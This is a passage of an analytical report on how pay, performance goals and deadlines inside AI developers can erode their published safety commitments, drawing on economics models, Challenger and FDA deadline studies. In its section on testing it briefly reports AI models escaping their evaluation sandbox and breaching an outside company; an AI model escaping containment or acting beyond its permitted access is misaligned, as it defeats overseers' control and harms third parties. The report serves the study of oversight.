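# Individual Incentives Inside AI Developers and the Erosion of Safety Commitments

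## What AI companies promise and who carries the promises out

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, secure, release or withhold those systems. The company makes these commitments, but its employees carry them out, and each employee has a manager, deadlines, a salary and often equity in the company. These create personal incentives that can support a commitment or work against it. Anyone judging how far to trust a developer's commitments therefore needs to know exactly what the company promised and which employees have to act on it.

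The law requires some of what AI companies promise. OpenAI, for example, has a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Beyond such duties, developers choose their own tests and thresholds and can change them.

### What a safety framework contains

Most commitments appear in a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The core commitment is usually that if a model can do a specified level of harm, the company will put specified protections in place before going further. Frameworks also set rules on how often to test, who is responsible and how the company may change the document, but not every developer includes every part. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,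 counted twelve companies whose policies dealt with accountability, nine that dealt with the frequency of testing and only eight that gave conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had become the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity, which obliged OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

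Anthropic relies more on published argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to issue a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets "alert thresholds" below those levels to provide a warning before a model reaches them.

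### Promises to test, secure, withhold, fund and disclose

Besides committing staff to test models for dangers, AI companies promise to protect the models from theft and tampering. The main concern is the weights, the numbers that training produces, because someone who steals them can remove the developer's safeguards. Google recommends a specified level of security for each of its critical levels, but it allows itself to accept less if it judges the existing protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

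Withholding a model costs a developer the most in the short run, because an unreleased model earns nothing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company's 2026 rewrite made that commitment partly dependent on what competitors do. A developer can also withhold a model without having promised to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

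Promises to fund safety work tend to be loose. Anthropic promises to "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects without committing to a sum. Safeguards also need computing power that no funding promise mentions and that someone inside the company has to give up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

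Promises to disclose are the easiest for outsiders to check, in that they can see whether a report appeared on time, but it is harder for them to judge what the company left out.

How firmly a commitment is worded matters as much as its type. Anthropic calls the goals in its published safety roadmap "not hard commitments". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of a certain kind on their most advanced models, but describes the full version of this as an aspiration. A company that falls short of an aspiration has not broken a promise, and its lawyers will be able to rebut a reviewer who says it has.

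### One promise, followed down to the people who keep it

A company might promise to test every model for dangerous abilities before release. Keeping that promise requires several local decisions, which are choices by one employee, manager or team that affect whether the company keeps a commitment.

Engineers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, but a test result describes only the version tested, so somebody has to decide when to freeze the model. Freezing it late leaves the testers little time, while freezing it early means the public may get a version that nobody tested. Google promises a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, staff first decide whether there has been a "substantial modification", by asking whether the new version has meaningfully greater abilities and whether the gain could undermine the earlier case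 that the risk was acceptable. Google uses the last fully assessed version as its baseline. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise ten small upgrades could add up to a large one without any of them prompting a new test. But an employee's judgment that an upgrade is minor can still decide whether the full test happens. Google also allows itself to skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

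The length of a test also affects its result. Testers have to draw out what a model can do, a process called elicitation. One basic technique, best-of-N, gives the model several attempts at a task and keeps the best. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of single attempts, and the tester can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A tester short of time or computing power can cut the ten attempts to one and still truthfully report having run the test. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests lacked best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that the tests had badly understated the models' abilities, and it began tracking such gaps.

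At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and makes a recommendation, and management decides. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and gives no name or job title. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's governance section thin. The people who review results can also change roles. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, as Constantin recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

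Whether a model passes is also partly a matter of judgment. If a Google model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level. If they find it still distant and the risk acceptable, they may update the alert threshold. That is reasonable where the first threshold was too cautious, but it can also be a way to avoid acting on an inconvenient result, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had happened. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, similarly complained that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse.

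Staff also make local decisions during testing. In late May 2026 OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and let the evaluation run. The company later said that earlier signals could have prevented its models' breach of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The choice to let an evaluation continue can come from a deadline, habit or an honest misreading of the risk. OpenAI has since written a procedure for when its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because the default is now to pause when they are unsure, no engineer has to persuade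 colleagues to stop in the middle of a run.

### How a commitment erodes

Erosion is the weakening of a commitment, and it takes three forms:

- Breach: in 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out.
- Open revision: Anthropic then published a new policy that lengthened the interval to six months.
- Meeting the wording while emptying it of effect: a team (an imaginary one) runs every test on the list but allows the model a single attempt at each.

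A weaker promise does not always mean weaker protection. Anthropic said that the three extra days had allowed better elicitation and that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk. Its reasoning is plausible, since a careful test twice a year may well catch more than a hurried one every quarter. But Anthropic was assessing its own conduct, and the public knows about the extra days only because the company disclosed them. The third form of erosion may never become public this way, because the people involved can still meet every formal requirement.

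### How companies pay and judge their staff

Salary is the fixed part of an employee's pay. A bonus is paid on top of salary, usually once a year, and depends on the company's results, the employee's own results or both. Equity is pay in shares or in rights to shares. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price set now, so it is worth exercising only if the share price ends up above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share on a future date if they meet certain conditions.

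Employees usually have to stay at the company to gain full ownership of their equity, on a schedule called vesting. Someone who receives 400 shares that vest evenly over four years owns 100 after the first year and gives up the other 300 by resigning then. Equity gives employees a financial stake in the company's value and makes it expensive to resign in protest.

In performance reviews, held once or twice a year, a manager rates an employee's work against agreed goals, often using comments from colleagues. In many companies, managers then meet to compare ratings across teams. The rating helps determine the employee's bonus, further equity grants and promotion, which raises both salary and standing. The rating depends heavily on the wording of the goals. If two testers each spend three extra days testing a model, one whose goal is to support a March launch will get a different review from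 one whose goal is to find out what the model can do.

Employees also have motives besides money and rank. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company had a reputation for some responsible practice. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable. People who chose an employer for its caution may resist pressure that others would give in to.

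### The decision table

A reviewer can connect promises with pay by drawing up a decision table. For each commitment, the table lists the decision that keeps it, who makes that decision, what that person gains or loses, and who can overrule them. Here is one row for an imaginary developer.

| Commitment | Decision that keeps it | Who takes it | What that person gains or loses | Who can overrule them |
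|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every new model for dangerous abilities before release | Finish all the planned attempts at each task, even if the launch date slips | Head of the testing team | Finishing: misses a team goal tied to the launch, which lowers the rating and the bonus. Stopping early: no immediate cost, but damage to reputation if the model later causes harm | Head of product, who can order the release; the chief executive, who settles disputes |

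Each row should hold a decision that somebody could get wrong on a particular day, so "ensure adequate testing" is too vague. The third column should name a job, not a department. The fourth should cover the consequences for that person of both keeping and breaking the promise, since the harm from keeping it matters less if breaking it would harm them more. In the row above, delay hurts them this year, while haste hurts them later and perhaps never. The last column shows whether anybody with different incentives can step in. Here the head of product also wants the launch, so only the chief executive is left to do so.

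### What outsiders can see

An outsider filling in the same row for Google from public documents can write down the commitment and part of the decision, but has only the unnamed governance function for the third column and a mention of "escalation procedures" for the last. Anthropic gives more detail. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the company's oversight bodies must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Neither company's governance section covers what any of these people gain or lose.

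Some promises can be traced through public records. Anthropic posts successive versions of its policy, most with the changes marked, and promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public Risk Reports. It also keeps a dated archive of former safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding ways around the company's safeguards that would match or beat the outside participants in its bug bounty. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. Outsiders can check the dates, but Anthropic itself made the comparison with the bug bounty participants.

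Employees see much more. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, and its board receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches. A few outsiders have partial access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei describes as having employee-like access, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, encourages similar steps elsewhere. However, access to models and risk analyses does not automatically extend to personnel matters. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers judge the information, reasoning and redactions in a Risk Report and recommend ways to reduce risk, but their listed tasks do not include reviewing how the company rewards the people who did the testing.

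Developers rarely publish bonus criteria, review forms or the reasons behind promotions. Companies with shares listed in the United States generally have to disclose how they pay their top executives, but the head of a testing team is rarely one of them. A director or an internal auditor can ask for the testing team's goals and its last round of reviews, and an employee can read their own goals and reviews. Most other people have to piece the fourth column together from court records, job advertisements and what former staff will say.

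## Why rewarding one kind of work reduces another

A company can sincerely want careful testing and still reward its staff for something else. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr called this the "folly of rewarding A while hoping for B" and urged organisations to reward the behaviour they wanted. An AI developer that hopes for thorough tests but promotes people for launching on time fits his description. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) later criticised much of the research on the subject for reducing the reward system to the bonus plan. Promotion, praise and the choice of projects also reward people, and they can favour launch work even at a company that pays no launch bonus.

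When a company increases the reward for launch work, employees may do less safety work than before, rather than adding the extra launch work on top. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which is that the two kinds of work compete for the same person's time and attention. Their opening example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. One teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

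### How a launch reward lowers safety effort

Suppose an employee divides effort between launch work, e₁, and safety work, e₂. Each unit of launch effort brings a reward of b₁ and each unit of safety effort a reward of b₂. The effort also has a cost to the employee, in time and fatigue:

cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + g·e₁·e₂

This version of the formula comes from Bénabou and Tirole's *Bonus Culture* (2016). The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is harder than the one before. The number g, between 0 and 1, measures how much harder work on one task makes work on the other. It is close to 0 if the employee can easily do both, and high for a tester with one week left before a launch.

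The employee chooses the efforts that make total reward minus cost as large as possible. At that point, one more unit of effort on either task costs exactly what it brings in:

b₁ = e₁ + g·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + g·e₁

The first equation gives e₁ = b₁ − g·e₂. Putting this into the second gives b₂ = g·b₁ + (1 − g²)·e₂, and therefore

e₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁) / (1 − g²)

The launch reward has a minus sign in the formula for safety effort. If g = 0.5 and both rewards are 0.6, safety effort is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.75 = 0.40. If the company raises the launch reward to 1 and leaves the safety reward unchanged, safety effort falls to (0.6 − 0.5)/0.75, or about 0.13, and launch effort rises from 0.40 to about 0.93. Total effort goes up, so the manager sees someone working harder. To keep safety effort at 0.40, the company would also have to raise the safety reward to 0.8.

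Safety effort falls to zero when g·b₁ equals b₂, which in this example happens at a launch reward of 1.2. The size of the effect depends heavily on g, as the figures below show for a safety reward of 0.6.

| g | Safety effort if launch reward is 0.6 | Safety effort if launch reward is 1 | Launch reward at which safety effort reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Never |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 3.00 |
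| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 |

Past the zero point, the formula gives a negative number, which can simply mean no safety effort. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that negative effort could also stand for harmful work that improves the measured result, such as devising schemes to deceive customers. A tester who searched for settings that let a model pass would be doing something similar.

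The numbers are invented, and field studies from other industries are a better guide to the size of the effect. Its direction depends on the tasks. If launch work makes safety work easier, g is negative and a launch reward increases both. An engineer who automates a set of tests may speed up the launch and make the testing more thorough. A reviewer should check that the two kinds of work compete before assuming that a launch bonus reduces safety work.

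### Conscience counts as a reward

The safety reward b₂ can include more than pay. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an employee's motive for unpaid work can include the wish to do the right thing, fear of stigma, concern for their legacy and the risk of personal legal liability.

Suppose the tester in the example receives no money for safety work, so her 0.6 motivation for it comes entirely from conscience. When the launch reward rises from 0.6 to 1, her safety effort falls by two-thirds even though her conscience is as strong as before, because each hour of testing now means giving up more launch reward. A developer can hire conscientious people and still lose most of their safety work by raising the rewards for shipping.

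### Why weak bonuses can be the best ones

Now take the company's side. Say that a unit of launch effort is worth V₁ to it and a unit of safety effort V₂, and that it has no usable measure of safety effort to pay on. Each extra unit of launch effort that a bonus brings out displaces g units of safety effort, so its net value is V₁ − g·V₂. Bénabou and Tirole show that the best bonus rate, for the company and its staff taken together, equals this net value:

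b₁ = V₁ − g·V₂

If launch work and safety work are each worth 1 and g = 0.5, the best launch reward is 0.5, half of what it would be if launch work were the employee's only task. If safety work is worth 2 instead, the best launch reward is zero. This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company. Counting that harm raises the value of safety work and lowers the best launch reward, so a developer that ignores it will tend to set launch rewards too high even if the rest of its calculation is correct.

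Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for luck in the measured task. Employees dislike pay that varies for reasons beyond their control, which is another argument for a small bonus. With the cost function above, their formula becomes

b₁ = (V₁ − g·V₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²))

where r is the employee's aversion to risk and σ² is the amount of noise in the measure.

In one of their cases, the best bonus is zero even if the measure is perfectly reliable. A home-renovation contractor divides time between finishing on schedule, which the owner can measure, and care and helpful advice, which the owner cannot. Time spent on punctuality reduces the time left for care, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to stop taking care, so a fixed fee works better. This result assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it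 as the owner asks. That seems reasonable for most salaried professionals, though it would fail for someone who did nothing unless paid by the piece.

A company can therefore protect work that it cannot measure by reducing the rewards for competing tasks, or by giving the two kinds of work to different employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that, where tasks divide cleanly, one employee should do the hard-to-measure tasks with weak incentives and another the easy-to-measure tasks with strong ones. They concede that some tasks do not divide, since a production worker can always trade care for speed. An AI developer can give its dangerous-ability tests to a separate team, but the engineers who build the model will still influence how late they stop changing it and how much time the testers get.

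A developer might accept all of this and still pay large bonuses, because it competes for staff. Bénabou and Tirole assume that employers cannot tell in advance who is most productive. A high salary attracts everybody, but a high bonus rate appeals most to people who expect to produce a lot, so competing employers use bonuses to identify them. Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that firms had copied each other's pay for fear of losing people.

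The effect can be large. Suppose that launch and safety work are each worth 1, that g = 0.5, and that strong employees produce a third of a unit more than ordinary ones for the same effort. If strong employees make up less than about 45% of the workforce, their bonus rate in the model is about 0.81 under full competition, compared with a best rate of 0.5. The higher rate reduces the safety effort of a strong employee whose conscience is worth 0.6 from 0.47 to 0.26. But if employers can see who is talented, competition in the model raises only fixed pay and leaves the bonus rate at its best level. The argument therefore applies better to the many staff without public records than to well-known AI researchers, whose records employers can read.

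### How small losses add up

Suppose that a safety commitment depends on ten local decisions by different people, and that each decision lowers the chance of the tests catching a dangerous model to 95% of its previous level. After all ten, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of what it was originally. If the full process would have caught 90% of dangerous models, the weakened one catches about 54%. To keep nine-tenths of the original chance, each decision would have to preserve about 99% of the previous level.

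The multiplication assumes the losses are independent. Two shortcuts that skip the same check do less damage than the figure implies, while removing both a safeguard and its backup does more. Either way, nobody in the chain gives up more than a twentieth, and each person may have a decent reason for doing so. The total loss becomes visible only when someone compares the final process with the original.

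The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known example of such a sequence. In January 1986 the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing its seven crew members, because seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket. The sociologist Vaughan (1997) describes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had come to accept damage to these seals over several years. The engineers had expected no damage. When they first found some, their analysis indicated that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed, so they judged the risk acceptable, and that decision became the precedent for later ones.

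In January 1985, a launch after three nights of severe cold produced the worst seal damage so far. The engineers thought such weather was unlikely to return and did not hurry to collect temperature data. By the middle of that year, the seals were eroding on every flight. The engineers had predicted the erosion, so they took it as confirmation that they understood the joint.

Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People reinterpret a sign of danger as acceptable, then judge the next sign by that new standard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls her work prescient, given NASA's loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The same could happen with Google's alert thresholds, which staff may update. After four or five updates, a reviewer should compare the current threshold with the first one as well as the previous one.

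Vaughan concluded from archival research that the managers had followed NASA's launch rules and made a mistake. She does not think greed or cynicism caused the disaster. The official commission had blamed managers for putting the schedule ahead of safety and breaking rules to do it. The engineers who objected on the night before the launch had themselves recommended the earlier flights. If managers had believed a morning launch was unsafe, they could have waited for the afternoon, when forecasters expected temperatures of at least 40 degrees Fahrenheit.

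This counts against any simple use of the multitask model, in which employees weigh rewards and choose. But Vaughan also found that schedule pressure greatly affected everyone involved. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, so its funding depended on frequent launches. The engineers knew the schedule mattered without being told, and on the last night they set their own deadline. Incentives had shaped what people considered normal. Staff at an AI developer might therefore honestly tell a reviewer that their bonus had never influenced a test, but that would not prove it hadn't.

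### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

Challenger involved one group of specialists and one component. The safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how a whole organisation can move towards an accident. He describes work as bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move it towards unsafe performance, while safety campaigns push the other way. Staff also keep trying small variations in how they work, and these can carry them over the safety boundary before they know where it is.

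Rasmussen applies this to the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Time pressure and the crew's working patterns had contributed to an unsafe docking procedure. People in different departments and companies had each tried to save money on their own part of the operation. None of them could tell how many defences were left, because that depended on what the others had done.

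*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his description into a computer simulation, and the simulated organisation drifted as he had predicted. The simulation confirms that these pressures are enough to produce drift. Because the modellers began with his assumptions, it does not show how often real organisations drift.

Rasmussen also points out that people at work almost never follow written procedures exactly, which is why civil servants can go on strike by obeying every rule. So after an accident, investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule. If an AI developer's testers skipped a required step before a bad release, a reviewer needs to know how often they had skipped it before releases that went well.

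### When several people share responsibility

Another weakness of a process with many participants is that each person may feel less responsible for acting, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Those who believed that one or four other people were also listening felt less personally responsible and were slower to report the emergency than those who believed they alone could hear it.

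In the multitask model, sharing responsibility lowers each person's b₂ because each expects a smaller share of the blame. With a launch reward of 1 and g = 0.5, a fall in b₂ from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces safety effort to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that each task should have a single owner, but for a different reason. When two people have bonuses for the same task, both bear the risk of bad luck in its measurement.

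The experiment involved people with no assigned duty, so it probably has little bearing on a named officer who has to sign a release. It is more relevant to a large meeting, such as the conference call that 34 people in three places held the night before the Challenger launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees, NASA managers challenged their analysis, and Thiokol left the call to confer. Four of its managers then reversed the advice. When NASA asked whether anybody had more to say, no one spoke. Vaughan attributes the silence mainly to rank, to rules about who could speak, and to the three groups being unable to see each other. While Thiokol conferred, a senior NASA manager had been listing the people he would need to call to stop the launch, but the engineers in Utah did not know this.

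### What can keep safety effort up without pay

People do plenty of safety work that nobody rewards, and the multitask model can account for this through b₂. Someone with a strong enough conscience will test carefully despite a large launch bonus. Companies can recruit such people, but keeping them in the majority is harder. Bénabou and Tirole raise the possibility that, as competition pushes pay up, people who come mainly for the money will displace those who care about the work itself.

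Professional norms can also help people resist schedule pressure. NASA's managers and engineers had called off many launches before Challenger. But the norms have to suit the decision. NASA's engineering culture required rigorous quantitative evidence, which made it harder to approve a flight on a hunch. The night before the Challenger launch, colleagues applied the same standard to the engineers' case for stopping. The engineers' charts contained inconsistencies and their temperature limit was based on qualitative observation, so their warning fell short of a standard that Vaughan thinks it should not have had to meet. An AI developer whose staff require solid proof of danger before delaying a release could make the same mistake while believing it was being rigorous.

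Repeated dealings work differently, through what an employee expects to happen later. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has the employee choose effort only once, and the two economists consider it best suited to pay over periods of up to about a year. Over a longer period, a manager who comes to know someone's work can reward care that no bonus formula could capture, and colleagues remember who cut corners. Suppose a shortcut gains a tester 1 unit today but loses them 10 if it is discovered. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 2, so the tester does the work properly. With a 5% chance, the expected loss is 0.5, so the tester is better off taking the shortcut. Reputation therefore protects tests whose failures soon become visible much better than it protects a test for a rare catastrophe, where a skipped check may never be discovered, or only after the tester has moved to another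 company.

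## What targets and bonuses did to safety in other industries

The multitask model predicts that rewarding one kind of work reduces another, but not by how much. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from students solving word puzzles, officials reviewing new drugs and companies trying to meet stock analysts' forecasts, and none of it comes from AI developers.

### Lying about a target missed by one word

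Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters, and repeated this for seven rounds. One group was told only to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, which only about the top tenth of people in a pilot had reached. A third had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

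The students then checked their own work, with dictionaries available, and reported for each round whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and their reports in separate sealed boxes, so a false claim seemed impossible to trace. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match every report to its workbook without learning anyone's name.

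| Group | Students | Falsely claimed nine words at least once | Claimed nine words after making exactly eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 6 (11%) | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal, no money | 44 | 10 (23%) | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal and $2 a round | 53 | 16 (30%) | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

In the two groups with goals, overstatement was clearly more common than understatement. In the do-your-best group, the two were about equally common. Some of the false claims could have been counting errors, but careless students should also have understated their results.

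The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant. The groups were too small to rule out an effect of money, but a target with no bonus attached may still tempt people to misreport. Only one student took money without also claiming to have earned it, and that student took a single dollar. Students who lied about missing the goal in some rounds and told the truth in others averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted missing it. Schweitzer and colleagues think that small lies are easier to justify to oneself and that a near miss is harder to admit. By the same reasoning, staff at an AI company would be more likely to misreport a safety test that a model narrowly failed than one it failed badly.

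The experiment has weaknesses. The result for the unpaid goal is barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.048), and the more usual two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The goal was so hard that even the paid group met it in only 24% of rounds. Nobody expected to be caught, and the researchers suggest that goals may do little to increase dishonesty where other people can see the work. Even without that scrutiny, about 70% of the students with a paid goal never lied.

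### The dispute over goal setting

Goal setting had a strong reputation when this experiment appeared. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, its leading advocates, had reviewed nearly 400 studies, most of which concentrated on its benefits. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argued that managers were overusing goal setting, and compared goals to a prescription drug with serious side effects, including cheating, excessive risk-taking and neglect of whatever the goal leaves out.

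Locke and Latham (2009) replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* They called the evidence "largely anecdotes" and asked whether the cheating in the word-puzzle experiment was "a typical finding". Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) quote these main charges in their rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*. They concede that the cheating was not typical, but point out that the usual goal-setting experiment gives participants no opportunity to cheat.

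Hundreds of experiments that could not have detected cheating are poor evidence that it is rare, but one experiment that did detect it does not establish that it is common. Ordóñez and colleagues accept that laboratory experiments are a poor way to measure how strong an effect is in a real organisation. Locke and Latham said they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. Both sides agree that goals can do harm, but they disagree about how often and how badly.

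The anecdotes cannot settle that, but some of them show how a target can lead to misconduct. In the early 1990s the retailer Sears set difficult goals for service advisers in its car-repair departments. California regulators found that the departments had performed unnecessary repairs 90% of the time, according to Schweitzer and colleagues. Sears's chairman admitted that the goal-setting process had "created an environment where mistakes did occur". Head office did not have to ask anyone to cheat, because the advisers had goals to meet and customers who could not easily tell whether a repair was needed.

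*Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey News, 2016) reports that leaders at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, responded to an ambitious waiting-list goal by falsifying the measure itself, creating a fake list that met the goal. It also describes a 2014 experiment by Welsh and Ordóñez that linked a succession of hard goals to exhaustion and unethical behaviour, although the goals increased effort at first. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months also gives its staff one hard goal after another.

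### Drug reviews against the clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer comparison, because its reviewers judge whether a product is safe enough to release. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the agency fees and it commits to deadlines. It has promised to decide on 90% of applications on time, which means within ten months for most drugs and six for priority ones. Missing the targets puts the fees at risk, which in 2008 covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on new drug reviews. Individual reviewers also face this pressure, because the FDA evaluates them on the proportion of applications they resolve on time, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020).

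In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. They found that 14% of these drugs and 3% of the others had a severe problem, meaning that they received a "black box" warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) or left the market. The FDA pointed out mistakes, and that July Carpenter published corrected figures of 15% for 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% for 226 others, as KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports. He admitted missing four or five warnings and said that the FDA's own records had missed others.

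The correction cut the ratio from nearly five to three. The percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs changes the ratio a lot. The FDA also published its own statistics, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among near-deadline drugs, but CTV News reported that the difference was not statistically significant. Withdrawals are so rare that such a test could easily miss a real effect.

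*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up with stronger results, began by confirming that deadlines changed when the FDA acted. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

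They then examined 337 drugs, taking account of the disease, the drug's novelty and the manufacturer's experience. For drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Evidence from the agency's advisory committees suggested that the rush might cut short the final discussions, in which staff settle a drug's warnings and plan how to manage its risks. Carpenter and colleagues write that the agency has an incentive to rush because the penalty for lateness is certain and quick, while the penalty for a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to arrive. The head of testing in the earlier decision table faced the same imbalance.

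The main weakness is that nobody assigned drugs to the deadline at random. A drug with troubling data may keep reviewers busy until the last month, and it would have caused problems however long the review took. Statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers can measure. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), whose team included an FDA economist, found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that the easily counted features of a review generally did not predict later safety events. They concluded that reviewers might have had no way to avoid those events with the data they had. However, Patient Care Online describes a study of 222 drugs from 2001 to 2010 that again linked near-deadline approval to later problems, though its period overlaps with Carpenter's, so the two studies must share many drugs.

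Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern around dates that were not official deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union and several Asian and European countries, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. The economists knew of no regulator that formally judged its staff on their output by the end of the year, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose in the week before Lunar New Year. Neither rise appeared elsewhere. The economists think officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

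Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. They were no more novel than the others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to reach reviewers in December. The American estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size, and the number of reports depends partly on how many people take a drug and who bothers to report. The European estimate is firmer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that faster approval may have helped patients in ways they could not measure, so they do not claim the rush did more harm than good.

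An announced demonstration or the last week before a holiday can rush a safety decision even if nobody's pay depends on the timing. A reviewer who looked only for launch bonuses would miss this pressure.

### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's quarterly earnings, and narrowly missing a forecast can lower the company's share price. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell 22%. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether managers put workers at risk when trying to avoid such a miss.

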